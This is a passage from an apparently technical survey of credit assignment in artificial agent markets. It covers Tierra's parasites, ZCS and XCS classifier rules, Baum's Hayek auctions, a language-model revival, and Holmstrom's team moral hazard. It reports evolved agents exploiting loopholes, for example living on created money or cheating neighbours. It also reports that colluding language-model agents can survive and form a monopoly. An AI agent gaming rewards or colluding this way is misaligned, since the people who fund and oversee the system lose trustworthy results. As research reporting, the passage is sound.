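| 80 | Ancestor | Runs its own copying code |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbor's copying code |
| 79 | Resistant host | Copies itself and keeps the 45-instruction parasite from spreading |
| 51 | New parasite | Uses resistant hosts and coexists with them |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copies itself and makes parasites copy it too |
| 61 | Social program | Copies itself only when next to a similar program |
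| 27 | Cheater | Makes social programs copy it |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. After each copy, it measures itself again and stores its own location and length in the processor's registers. A parasite that runs this code gets those values in its own registers and from then on spends its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. The original parasite only used its host's code and took none of its processor time.

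Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of very similar programs. Shorter, social programs then evolved that used a marker at the end of their neighbor's code to find their own beginning. A 27-instruction cheater exploited this by sitting between two of them, intercepting control as it passed from one to the other, and putting its own location and length in the registers.

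Competition also made programs more efficient. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that the shortest program that could copy itself had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps, making it 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. In another run, Tierra gave programs processor time in proportion to the memory they occupied. After 15 billion executed instructions, Ray found a program with 36 instructions that requested 72 spaces in memory and so received twice as much processor time as it would have otherwise. Its copying loop had also improved and now copied three instructions per pass. Selection favored both the faster loop and the request for unneeded memory because both led to more offspring.

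Memory in Tierra was free. Under Drexler and Miller's system of memory rent, the program would have had to pay for the 36 empty spaces, but padding would still have been profitable if the extra processor time were worth more than the rent.

Ray saw a benefit in parasites because they helped preserve diversity. He started one run with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only eight lengths remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture, 16 remained, including the parasite. But Ray valued diversity for its own sake, and he noted that his programs did no useful work. He proposed inserting parts of real applications into them and awarding processor time according to how well those parts performed, which would have given Tierra an external reward.

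Tierra is good evidence that parasites can arise quickly from random changes when programs can use one another's code for free. It is weaker evidence about markets with prices, where a host might charge parasites for using its copying code.

### ZCS and the rule that acts too often

Classifier systems already had an external reward, but Holland's full design was complicated and had often performed poorly. In 1994 Wilson published a simpler "zeroth-level" version, ZCS, which has no message list and no bidding. Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, describe its cycle:

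1. The system finds all the rules whose conditions match the current state.
2. It picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to strength, and takes the action that the rule recommends. All the matching rules that recommend the same action form the "action set."
3. Each rule in the action set gives up a fraction β of its strength. The system multiplies the total by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, and divides the result equally among the rules in the previous action set.
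4. If an external reward R arrives, the rules in the current action set share βR equally.
5. Matching rules that recommended other actions lose a fraction τ of their strength as a tax.

If S is the total strength of an action set and S(next) is that of the following one, the update is:

S ← S + β [R + γ S(next) − S]

This is a temporal-difference update that passes strength back along a sequence, as in the bucket brigade. When the genetic algorithm copies rules, the parents give half their strength to their offspring, so copying creates no new strength.

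In ZCS, an *overgeneral* rule that is right in some states and wrong in others can defeat a correct one. Suppose two states, X and Y, occur equally often, and every action earns its reward immediately:

| State | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1,000 |
| Y | 300 | 0 |

The best policy earns 1,300 per pair of states. Suppose the only rules are G, which takes action 1 in both states, and C, which applies only in Y and takes action 0. If G always acts, it earns 1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, so its strength settles near 500. C is always right, but its strength can't exceed 300. If the stronger rule always acts, G acts in Y as well, and the system earns only 1,000 per pair.

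ZCS gives C a chance by choosing at random. But this also helps G, which now acts less often in the state where it earns nothing. Its average income rises to 600, and it wins two thirds of its contests with C. The tax then makes matters worse, because C loses most of the contests and so pays it most often. With Wilson's original settings, β = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the strengths settle on average at about these levels:

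| How the system chooses in Y | Strength of G | Strength of C | How often G wins in Y | Reward per pair of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger rule always acts | 500 | 300 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Chance proportional to strength, no tax | 600 | 300 | 67% | 1,100 |
| Chance proportional to strength, with tax | 510 | 45 | 92% | 1,024 |

The genetic algorithm is then likely to delete C and copy G. Once C is gone, no rule takes action 0 in Y, so the system has lost what it had learned about that state.

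In Grefenstette's test of the bucket brigade, the useless rule R4 became strong because another rule paid it. Here neither rule pays the other, and all of G's strength comes from external reward that it helped to earn. Conserving money therefore would not prevent the problem. G survives because a single number combines its good results in X with its bad results in Y.

### Greedy rules in mazes

Cliff and Ross (1995), at the University of Sussex, reported the first reconstruction of ZCS in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*. They replicated Wilson's results and then gave the system a small memory. They also studied its failures in mazes where a simulated animal looks for food.

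In simple mazes with only one route to the food, ZCS could learn the route and later suddenly lose it, more often when the route was longer. Cliff and Ross attributed these breakdowns to two mechanisms acting together. First, rules that act near the food are stronger, so the genetic algorithm copies them "greedily," and the copies displace rules needed farther away. Second, some of the strong rules are overgeneral. They also match distant states, where the strength they gained near the food lets them outcompete the correct rules.

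In an internal market, agents working on the early steps of a long job could therefore disappear even though the final payment depends on them. The chain of rules A, B and C had the same problem while credit was still moving back to A. In ZCS the problem persists because the discount factor keeps the early rules weaker.

### When overgeneral rules become strong

Tim Kovacs analyzed when rules like G win. He called an overgeneral rule "strong" if it is stronger than a correct rule it competes with. His *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* describes strong overgeneral rules as the Achilles' heel of systems that select rules by strength.

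Kovacs writes in *Strength or Accuracy?* that these rules depend on a biased reward function, one under which correct actions earn more in some states than in others. If action 0 in Y also earned 1,000, C's strength would settle at 1,000, well above G's. When G always acts and the two states are equally common, G is stronger than C only if the reward in X is more than twice the reward in Y. If X occurs nine times out of ten, G averages 900, and the reward in X has to be only about 11 percent higher than the reward in Y.

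The owner of a system with immediate rewards could avoid the problem by paying the same for every correct action, but may have good reason to pay more for important work. An external funder that pays 1,000 for one kind of job and 300 for another creates the bias in the example.

In tasks that take several steps, equal rewards are not enough to stop overgeneral rules from becoming stronger than correct ones. Kovacs showed that all but trivial tasks of this kind are biased, even if the only external reward comes at the end, because earlier actions are worth less. Suppose that the correct action in state A earns 1,000 and ends the task, while the correct action in state B leads to A. With γ = 0.71, the setting Wilson used in ZCS, the correct action in B is worth 710. A wrong action in B wastes one step, so it is worth 0.71 × 710, or 504. A rule that acts equally often in both states, and is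 right in A but wrong in B, averages 752, which makes it stronger than the correct rule for B.

The overgeneral rule has this advantage at any discount factor between 0 and 1, because (1 + γ²)/2 is always greater than γ. Without a discount, the two rules would be equally strong, but the system would have no reason to prefer short routes. The bias also increases with distance from the final action. Five steps before it, the correct action is worth 180, while a rule that is right at the end and wrong at this point averages 564.

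### XCS, which rewards accurate predictions

Wilson's next system, XCS (1995), stopped using strength to decide which rules survive. Each rule stores a prediction p of the payoff it will receive, an estimate ε of its typical prediction error, and a fitness F. The genetic algorithm uses fitness, which depends on how accurate the predictions are, not how large the payoff is.

When an action set receives a payoff P, XCS updates each of its rules in five steps:

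1. Error: ε ← ε + β (|P − p| − ε)
2. Prediction: p ← p + β (P − p)
3. Accuracy: κ = 1 if ε is less than ε₀, and otherwise κ = α (ε₀/ε)^ν
4. Relative accuracy: κ′ = κ divided by the sum of κ for all rules in the action set
5. Fitness: F ← F + β (κ′ − F)

The constant ε₀ is the error the system tolerates, and α and ν determine how sharply accuracy drops beyond it. A new rule's fitness is at first a simple average of its relative accuracies so far. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown trace three successive versions of the accuracy formula in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*. In a task with several steps, P also includes γ times the highest payoff XCS predicts for the next state.

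To choose an action, XCS averages the predictions of the rules recommending each action, giving more weight to fitter rules. Typically, it takes the action with the highest average on half its trials and a random action on the rest. The genetic algorithm selects parents from within one action set, so a rule for Y doesn't have to compete with high-payoff rules for X to reproduce.

In the two-state example, with ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5, the rules that take part would settle at about these values:

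| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In X, take action 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| In Y, take action 0 | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| In Y, take action 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G: in X or Y, take action 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |

G is accurate in neither state. In X, it shares an action set with a fully accurate rule, which takes nearly all the fitness.

XCS needs the rule for taking action 1 in Y, even though that rule earns nothing. Relative accuracy compares a rule only with others in its action set. If G were the only rule recommending action 1 in Y, XCS would predict 500 for that action and choose it over the correct action, for which it predicts 300. Once a mutation produces the rule that accurately predicts 0, that rule gains nearly all the fitness in this action set. The prediction for action 1 then falls to about 0, and XCS takes action 0 whenever it isn't exploring, earning 1,300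 per pair of states.

Wilson tested XCS on a maze and on the multiplexer, a standard logic puzzle. In the six-bit version, the first two bits form a binary number that selects one of the other four bits, and the answer is that bit's value. One accurate rule is "if 000###, answer 0," where # matches either 0 or 1. A rule with the same condition and the answer 1 is always wrong, but its prediction of zero payoff can be accurate. Sixteen such rules, eight always right and eight always wrong, cover all 128 combinations of input and answer. In 1997 Kovacs found that XCS reliably evolved complete, accurate and minimal sets of rules for logic functions of this kind.

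XCS later solved several standard problems optimally, while ZCS's early results had been good but not optimal. XCS became the most widely used classifier system. Bull and Kovacs also describe a mathematical model in which selecting by accuracy always worked against an incorrect rule, however small its fault. Selecting by strength, without sharing payoffs, sometimes favored the incorrect rule. In the same model, selecting by accuracy was more sensitive to the mutation rate.

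### What XCS gives up

XCS needs more rules and more exploration. In the two-state example, two rules would be enough to act correctly, but a complete map of payoffs needs four. If each state had ten actions and only one was right, most of the rules would describe actions that the system should never take. Exploration also reduces reward. Even after XCS has learned the task perfectly, it averages 975 per pair of states if it acts at random on half its trials. That is slightly less than a system that lets G act every time, so the owner benefits only after reducing exploration.

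Overgeneral rules can also return in long tasks. Kovacs called an overgeneral rule a "fit overgeneral" if it does well in the competition to reproduce. With γ = 0.71 and a final reward of 1,000, the correct action ten steps before the final one is worth 33. One step earlier, a wrong action that wastes a step is worth 16. A rule that is right in the nearer state and wrong in the farther one predicts about 24, with an error of about 8. If ε₀ is 10, XCS treats the rule as fully accurate. XCS had difficulty learning correct predictions in Woods14, a maze with a long route to the food. Later researchers overcame this by changing how XCS updates its predictions and using a low ε₀.

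For an internal market, the greatest loss in XCS is that a rule can't spend its fitness or pay it to a supplier. A central program also has to calculate fitness by comparing every prediction with the payoff that followed. In return, XCS resolves the conflict that Wilson and Goldberg had noticed in using strength both to choose actions and to decide which rules to copy. XCS uses predicted payoff to choose actions and accuracy to decide which rules to copy, so a rule can't multiply just because it is associated with a large reward.

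But an accurate rule is not necessarily useful. A rule that correctly predicts a payoff of 0 for a useless action can be as fit as one that correctly predicts 1,000. This works in XCS because the system needs both rules and tends to delete rules from crowded action sets, which limits how many copies of an easy prediction it keeps. If a market of more complicated agents rewarded accuracy alone, it would probably fill up with agents that predicted trivial things.

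### Sharing payoffs among similar rules

Bull and Hurst defended selection by strength in *ZCS Redux* (2002), arguing that ZCS could perform optimally with suitable settings because its rules share payoffs.

Suppose the system in the two-state example has ten rules that take action 1 only in X and three that take action 0 only in Y. The ten share a reward of 1,000 and the three share 300, so each rule earns 100 when it acts. If a copy of G is added, 11 rules share the reward in X, and each gets 91. G also sometimes acts in Y, where it earns nothing, so without the tax its strength settles at about 76. This makes it the weakest rule and the most likely to be deleted.

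Sharing also keeps the numbers of different rules in balance. If rules for X multiply, each one's share falls below the share each rule for Y receives, and selection begins to favor the rules for Y. Under sharing, a higher reward supports more copies of a rule without making each copy stronger.

Unlike the equal split in the example of three agents and one reward, the one in ZCS doesn't favor idle agents, because rules aren't charged for running and only those that recommended the chosen action get a share. If agents had to pay for computing time, an equal split would again favor the agent in each group that spent the least on it.

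Earlier work had also supported sharing. In 1989 Robert Smith and Manuel Valenzuela-Rendón modeled a population of all 18 possible rules with two-symbol conditions and a one-digit action. The genetic algorithm kept a complete set of rules for two of three logic tasks with sharing, and for none of them without it. It failed on the third task because crossover between useful rules always produced useless ones. In 1994 Jeffrey Horn and colleagues calculated that sharing could preserve two kinds of rule for a very long time, but that this protection weakened as the situations the rules covered overlapped more. This is a concern with overgeneral rules because they overlap with the correct rules they could replace.

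Bull and Hurst used simple equations to model how the strengths and numbers of rules change, then tested ZCS in the mazes Woods1, Woods14 and Woods101, where it performed optimally. Much of the criticism of ZCS, and of selection by payoff in general, had rested on its poor results in these mazes with Wilson's original settings. Selecting agents by income therefore does not inevitably produce overgeneral rules.

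This remedy is delicate, however, because ZCS remains particularly sensitive to some of its settings. Sharing works only if the rules' strengths adjust to the current number of rules before the genetic algorithm uses those strengths to choose which rules to copy and delete. The system must also recognize which agents are doing the same job. In ZCS, those agents recommend the same action in the same state, but they would be much harder to identify in a market of varied programs. Eric Baum instead looked for a remedy in property rights and designed a market that sells control of the whole world to one agent at a time.

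## Baum's Hayek machine, which sells the whole world to one agent at a time (1996–2004)

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought that Holland's classifier systems went wrong because no rule had a clear right to the reward. A rule could receive a share just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action made the result worse.

Baum's remedy was to sell the whole world, meaning the puzzle or task the system is working on, to one agent at a time. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced a program that does this, the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Only the owner of the world can act on it, collect the resulting reward, and sell the world to the next owner.

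### How a sale works

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe the third version, Hayek3, in the most detail. Each agent is a small program with some wealth. The system works on a problem through a series of auctions:

1. Each agent simulates its program on the current state of the world and calculates a number, which serves as its estimate of how valuable the resulting state would be.
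2. It bids that number or all its wealth, whichever is lower.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction. The first winner has no one to pay, so its money leaves the system.
4. The winner carries out its program's actions on the real world and collects any external reward.
5. If the problem isn't over, the next auction begins, and the winner of that auction pays the current owner.

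The owner can bid too. If it bids the most, it pays itself and keeps the world, so no other agent can force it to sell.

Suppose three agents solve a problem worth 100. A bids 40 and makes the first moves, B bids 70 and continues, and C bids 95 and finishes:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, which leaves the system | 70 from B | 30 |
| B | 70 to A | 95 from C | 25 |
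| C | 95 to B | 100 in external reward | 5 |

A earns the most, even though it never receives the external reward, because it bought the world at a low price. If a new agent, D, outbids B by offering 90, then leaves the world in a state for which nobody will bid more than 20, D loses 70. In the bucket brigade, a later rule would have had to pay a fixed share of its strength for that state. Hayek3's agents calculate a bid for each state, so they can offer 95 for one and 20 for another, provided their programs can distinguish the two.

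New agents are mutated copies of rich ones. When an agent's wealth exceeds ten times a set starting sum, it creates a copy and gives it that sum from its own wealth. The new agent then pays its creator a tenth of its profits plus a small constant amount. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting sum, the system removes it and returns what is left to its creator. For example, if D started with 100 and has 30 left, its creator gets back 30 and has lost 70, so agents that create bad agents become poorer.

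All agents also pay a tax on every instruction they run, usually a millionth of a unit of money. The designers set the rate of this tax, which is Hayek3's only charge for computing. The auctions sell control of the world, not processor time. Nearly every agent has to simulate its program in every auction to calculate a bid, so a population of 1,000 may run close to 1,000 simulations to choose one winner.

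To start the economy, Baum and Durdanovic wrote one agent by hand, called Seed, which never bids and only creates random programs. The starting sum is zero at first, so creating agents costs nothing. When one of Seed's descendants earns the first reward, the starting sum rises to equal the largest reward, and from then on only agents with money can create others.

### When a newcomer can make a profit

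Baum and Durdanovic's central claim is that a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total payment from the world. The claim assumes that every resource has an owner, all trades are voluntary, money is conserved, and agents are rational in the sense that they accept only profitable trades.

Because agents can't create money or steal it, a newcomer can profit only by earning money from the world or by selling to a willing buyer. The buyer agrees because it expects to profit too, so some agent in the sequence must eventually collect money from the world. Baum and Durdanovic thought that Eurisko, Tierra and classifier systems each broke at least one of these conditions, which let agents profit while harming the system.

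In the three-agent sale, the claim holds only after prices adjust. Suppose a newcomer does exactly what B does but bids 80. It sells to C for 95 and makes 15, while B makes nothing and the world still pays 100, so the newcomer has profited without adding anything. B could have kept its place by bidding up to 95. Once competition has raised each agent's bid to the value of the state that agent produces, A, B and C all bid nearly 100. A newcomer can then profit only by bringing in more reward or getting the same reward with less computing.

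Agents have some incentive to resist this adjustment, because a winner pays its own bid and earns more by bidding less. Later work on auction-based reinforcement learning used second-price auctions to remove that incentive.

The claim also depends on agents refusing trades that would lose them money, yet Hayek3's agents start as random programs. Baum expected irrational agents to lose their money to the others and disappear. In a 1998 paper, he compared his result for rational agents to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics, which is roughly that a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. For agents that start with little knowledge, the paper's abstract offers only a conjecture, supported by two working programs. A discussion group, the Emergent Epistemology Salon, reproduced part of the abstract in *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics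 of Intelligence* (2007).

Bankruptcy removes only agents that lose money overall, so an agent can survive despite making some losing trades. Suppose a buyer bids 60 in four equally common states that its program can't tell apart. Three of them lead to a reward of 100 and the fourth leads to nothing. The buyer receives 75 on average, so it survives with an average profit of 15 per purchase. A supplier that always delivers the fourth state also survives, because it gets 60 each time for a state worth nothing. This is how the useless rule R4 prospered in Grefenstette's test of the bucket brigade, and it can happen in Hayek3 without theft or counterfeiting.

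The arrangement ends if a mutation produces an agent that recognizes the fourth state. That agent can bid 61 in the other three states and make 39 each time. The old buyer then buys only in the fourth state, where it loses 60 on every purchase. It goes broke, and the supplier loses its customer. How well the market removes parasites therefore depends on how quickly mutation produces agents that recognize states more accurately.

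The discussion group also considered "agents with good insights but bad business sense." In Hayek3, an agent that does useful work but overbids goes broke just as a useless one does, but a rich agent can survive many mistakes. If the starting sum is 200 and an agent has 1,500, it can lose 13 per problem for 100 problems before the system removes it.

Finally, the claim concerns only how much the world pays, and not whether it pays for the right thing.

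### Blocks World

The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of colored blocks. The first stack is a model of height n, and the other three hold the same assortment of colors in random order. The system has to copy the model onto the second stack by moving only top blocks, then declare the job finished. It earns n if the copy is right and nothing if the copy is wrong or the moves run out. With three colors, there are about 10⁹⁵ different models of height 200.

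Baum and Durdanovic started the system on one-block problems and moved to larger ones as it improved. They also gave it a function, NumCorrect, that counts how many blocks match the model from the bottom up. With this help, Hayek3 solved 100-block problems almost every time, and the best run solved almost 90 percent of 200-block problems. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, each making tens of moves, although the only external reward came at the end. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium.

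The population usually contained 1,000 or more agents of three kinds, which Baum and Durdanovic called cleaners, stackers and closers. Almost all of them bid roughly a constant times NumCorrect, plus another constant that was higher for cleaners. Suppose, for a ten-block problem, that every agent bids 0.8 for each block that would be correct after its moves, and that cleaners add 2 and closers add 0.5:

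| Position | Winner | Winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| One correct block, with a wrong one on top | A cleaner, which removes the wrong block | 2.8 |
| One correct block | A stacker, which adds four correct blocks | 4.0 |
| Five correct blocks | A stacker, which adds the other five | 8.0 |
| Ten correct blocks | A closer, which declares the job finished and earns 10 | 8.5 |

Every agent in this sequence makes a profit. The bids, rather than a program, determine the roles and when cleaning stops. The strategy fails when the next block needed is under five or ten others and no agent's program can dig it out.

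The other methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried did much worse:

| Method | Largest problems solved |
|---|---|
| Hayek3 with NumCorrect | 100 blocks almost always, 200 in most cases in the best run |
| Hayek3 without NumCorrect | About 50 blocks |
| Temporal-difference learning with a neural network | 4 blocks, or 8 with NumCorrect |
| Genetic programming | 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block problems |
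| Hill climbing, which keeps small changes that help | About 4 blocks |

Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs, used the same programming language as Hayek3, so that comparison is fairly direct. The neural network had an easier task because the researchers ended each of its attempts when the stack was right, but its input included only the top five blocks of each stack. A planning program by Jana Koehler had stacked 100 blocks in 11 minutes, though it was given the goal and all its blocks started on the table.

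These comparisons are good evidence that Hayek3 assigned credit along much longer chains than the alternatives did. They are weaker evidence that the problem is hard, because Baum and a colleague worked out by hand a method that solves any such puzzle in 4n log₂(k) grabs and drops, where k is the number of colors.

Without NumCorrect, the agents evolved an approximation of it. Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, and mutation could replace the random choice with whichever piece worked better. With this instruction, the agents consistently found the exact function. But the evolved function ran so slowly that after a week the system could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

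### Rubik's cube and Rush Hour

For harder puzzles, Baum and Durdanovic added agents that only create or modify other agents. If such an agent writes a profitable program, it receives part of the profit. If it modifies an existing program, it shares the payment with the holders of rights in the original. Miller and Drexler had sketched similar royalties for a market-based Eurisko. On Blocks World, the system did 30 to 50 percent better with these creators than when it replaced their creations with random mutations. But the creators used so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler one without them.

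Hayek3 learned to solve about half of a thoroughly scrambled Rubik's cube. In one set of runs, the reward depended on how many small cubes were correctly placed, counted in a fixed order, and the system learned to place about ten, the first layer and two pieces of the second. In another run, it earned money only for complete solutions, and it solved 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 percent of those scrambled with 30. One version of the puzzle also counted turning the whole cube as a move, which might explain why the scores for complete solutions look so much better.

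In the runs with partial rewards, an agent could declare the job finished and collect money for a partly solved cube. Runs that rewarded only complete solutions also stalled, so the choice of reward was not the main obstacle. As more of the cube became correct, making progress without undoing earlier work required longer programs. Mutation was increasingly unlikely to produce these, and the market could reward a useful program only after mutation had produced it.

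Rush Hour is a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars around a six-by-six grid to let a marked car out. Hayek3 learned on easier versions of the 40 puzzles, with some cars removed. Across all its runs it solved 15 of the full puzzles, while genetic programming solved none. A typical run could solve about five at any one point, and the best solved nine.

One of these solutions took five auctions. The profits below follow from the recorded bids, before taxes and payments to creators:

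| Agent | Winning bids | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| a1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| a1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| a1198 | 13.741, then 13.853 to itself | 13.853 from itself, then a reward of 13 | −0.741 |

Agent a1198 kept the world by outbidding every other agent in the last auction. It overestimated the reward and lost money, but survived because it made a profit on other puzzles. Bids stayed low when the system was not close to a solution.

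### Breaking the rules on purpose

Baum and Durdanovic tested their economic principles by violating them. In some runs, new agents received money from outside instead of from their creators. In others, bugs in the code created money. Each time, the agents quickly found ways to live on the new money, and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared. Baum explains in *What Is Thought?* (2004) that solving real problems is very hard, and that "an evolutionary program will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply" (quoted in Somers, *Compuchemical Economies*, 2010).

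Losing money too fast was just as harmful. When the tax rose above a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, the economy collapsed into a collection of essentially random agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each run 500 instructions per auction and a 200-block problem takes 100 auctions, for a total of 50 million instructions. A tax of a millionth of a unit per instruction would take 50 of the 200-unit reward, but a tax of a hundred-thousandth would come to 500, so the system would run out of money even if it solved every problem.

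To test property rights, they chose the winner of each auction at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as ZCS does. The highest bidder could then lose the world to a lower bidder, and an owner could no longer refuse to sell. In these runs, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

This result is weaker evidence for property rights than it looks, because random selection also makes long sequences unreliable. If one agent bids 10 and 999 others each bid 1, the high bidder wins about 1 percent of the time. Even if the right agent won 95 percent of the auctions, it would win 100 in a row less than 1 percent of the time. The runs with created money are a cleaner test, since agents could still choose the best action, but Baum and Durdanovic describe them without giving scores.

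### Why bids have to rise

Baum and Igor Durdanovic, also at NEC, changed the agents' programming language in each version:

| Version | Agents' programs | Results on Blocks World |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek1 | Simple if-then rules | Problems of any size, but only with rewards for partial progress |
| Hayek2 | Machine code modeled on Tierra's | Better than hill climbing and genetic programming |
| Hayek3 | Nested expressions | Up to 200 blocks |
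| Hayek4 | Rules that rewrite strings of symbols | Problems of any size |

Baum reported in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) that Hayek1 solved arbitrary Blocks World problems when it received intermediate rewards and simple features of the puzzle. The intermediate rewards made up for a weakness in the rules, under which an agent pays its own bid and receives the next agent's bid, so it profits only if higher-bidding agents usually follow it or it earns a reward itself.

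A human programmer would often want the opposite order. For example, a rule that clears an obstruction should take priority over routine work, so the programmer might have it bid 80 while the routine rule bids 50. But the first rule then loses 30 every time it acts, and the market eliminates it. So some useful programs that a person could write in the language can't survive as economies.

The economists Lettau and Uhlig independently found a related problem in classifier systems in *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming* (1995). These systems may fail to learn the best decision rule even when it is available, because a bad decision in good times can seem better than a good decision in bad times. Hayek3 reduced the problem by letting each agent calculate its bid from the current state, so the same agent could bid 3 early in a problem and 80 near the end.

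Even with a sound payment rule, Hayek needed a language in which small random changes often produce something useful. Baum and Durdanovic (2002), in *Toward Code Evolution by Artificial Economies*, reported that Hayek2 evolved code that solved Blocks World problems, but in their paper on Hayek3 they called Hayek2's language ineffective and incomprehensible to humans.

### A reproduction and one bit of memory

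In 2001, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber reported in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Hayek4 was "rather difficult to reproduce" and that several settings needed careful tuning. When they supplied the five rules that Baum and Durdanovic's system had discovered, their version reliably built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. When it had to discover its own rules, it usually stopped improving at five blocks.

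The reproduction differed from the original in several ways, including a fixed reward of 100 for every problem, so its failure doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong. It does suggest that Hayek4 was less robust than Hayek3, whose behavior Baum and Durdanovic reported to be largely insensitive to its settings. New agents caused part of the trouble. They always won their first auctions by bidding slightly more than the current best bid, which interrupted sequences that already worked. Progress slowed considerably even when the new agents were unmutated copies.

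Kwee and colleagues then gave the agents one bit of memory and tested them in an adapted version of the maze Woods101. Two positions in the maze look identical, but the food lies to the east of one and to the west of the other, so an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings can't know which way to go. After about 1,000 attempts, the system had learned to set the bit to 0 on the left side of the maze and 1 on the right, and to read it before turning. The bit was part of the world, so each owner sold it along with everything else, and an agent could earn money by leaving it in a state the next owner could use.

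The population grew to 1,000 or more agents, then shrank to eight. All eight bid 100, the full value of the reward, so none made any further profit. Their wealth ranged from about 103 to 951, but by then it reflected how much each agent had earned before competition raised prices, not how much the system depended on that agent.

Kwee and colleagues also credited Jürgen Schmidhuber with part of Baum's solution. In 1987, Schmidhuber had designed systems that conserved money except for consumption and external reward. But those systems did not fully enforce property rights, so agents could steal money and use it for a while without contributing anything.

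### The same sale between language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the Hayek machine with agents that all use the same language model, whose weights never change. Each agent has one prompt that determines when it can bid and another that determines what it does. As in Baum's design, the winner pays the previous winner, acts alone and collects any external reward.

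Bids no longer depend on the state. A new agent bids just above its highest-bidding rival, so it wins its first auction, and its bid then stays fixed. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose bids and making them proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They noted Baum's finding that adaptive bids can cause speculative bubbles.

They also proved that if a situation keeps recurring with stable payoffs, and nearly optimal newcomers keep appearing while bids are too low, the highest surviving bid settles within a small margin below the value that the best available agent could achieve. This supports Baum's argument, but it assumes that the system keeps producing good newcomers, which Hayek3 had failed to do on Rubik's cube.

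On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9 percent correct to 57.0 percent in its best run, compared with 51.9 percent for a single agent without those limits. The average over several runs was lower, at 43.9 percent. In a test on financial research, Qi and colleagues removed one part of the economy at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy |
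|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without mutated copies of rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without new agents based on failed ones | 26.0% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from replacing and rewriting agents, with a smaller contribution from the auctions.

The procedure published by Qi and colleagues gives each new agent some starting wealth without taking it from the creator. Baum and Durdanovic had seen cooperation break down when new agents received money from outside. Qi and colleagues report no such breakdown, perhaps because they charge every agent rent and because their runs were short, with only 30 training tasks in finance. Hayek3 trained on hundreds of thousands of problems, so agents that exploited a loophole would have had far more time to evolve.

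They also found that bankruptcy does not always eliminate colluding agents. A colluding group, like the ring of heuristics in a market-based Eurisko, can survive if it at least breaks even with outsiders, and it may become a monopoly.

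## Paying each agent for the difference it makes (1982–2021)

In the example of two workers and an idle agent, the idle agent earned the most because all three received the same share of the reward. Dividing the reward differently would not have solved the problem completely. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied teams in which only the total output is visible, not each member's effort. He showed that no rule that always divides the full output among the members can make the efficient level of effort an equilibrium, where no member gains by changing its effort alone. Holmstrom was writing about people, but the result applies to any agents whose effort is costly, including programs that pay for computing time.

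### Why dividing the whole output fails

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short derivation. Let x be the team's output, e(i) the effort of agent i, v(i) the cost of that effort, and s(i) the agent's pay, which depends only on x. Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add exactly as much output as it costs:

extra output from i's effort = extra cost of i's effort

But agent i compares the cost with the extra pay it receives:

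i's share of extra output × extra output from i's effort = extra cost of i's effort

Both equations can hold only if i's share of extra output is 1, so every agent has to receive the whole of any increase. But if the team always divides exactly what it produces, the shares of any increase add up to 1, so two or more agents cannot each receive the whole of it.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth rules, not rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The full proof covers both. Suppose output falls short by a small amount ε. Nobody knows who shirked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. With n agents, the cuts must total about nε, but the team has only ε less to divide.

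The loss can be large. Suppose two agents each produce 10 per unit of effort, and effort e costs an agent e²/2. The efficient effort is 10 each, which produces 200 at a total cost of 100, for a surplus of 100. If the agents share the output equally, each receives only 5 of every 10 it produces, so it stops at an effort of 5. Output is then 100, the total cost is 25, and the surplus is 75. With ten such agents, each stops at an effort of 1, and the surplus is 95 out of a possible 500.

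Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outside party run the payments, so that the agents' total pay doesn't have to equal their output. In the two-agent example, an external funder could pay each agent 60 if output reaches 200 and nothing otherwise. An agent that did slightly less would save a little effort but lose 60, so an effort of 10 each is now an equilibrium, and the funder keeps 80. But both agents doing nothing is an equilibrium too, because an agent working alone would need an effort of 20, at a cost of 200, to earn its 60. The funder would also gain by bribing an agent to fall just short of the target, because if output is 199, it keeps all 199.

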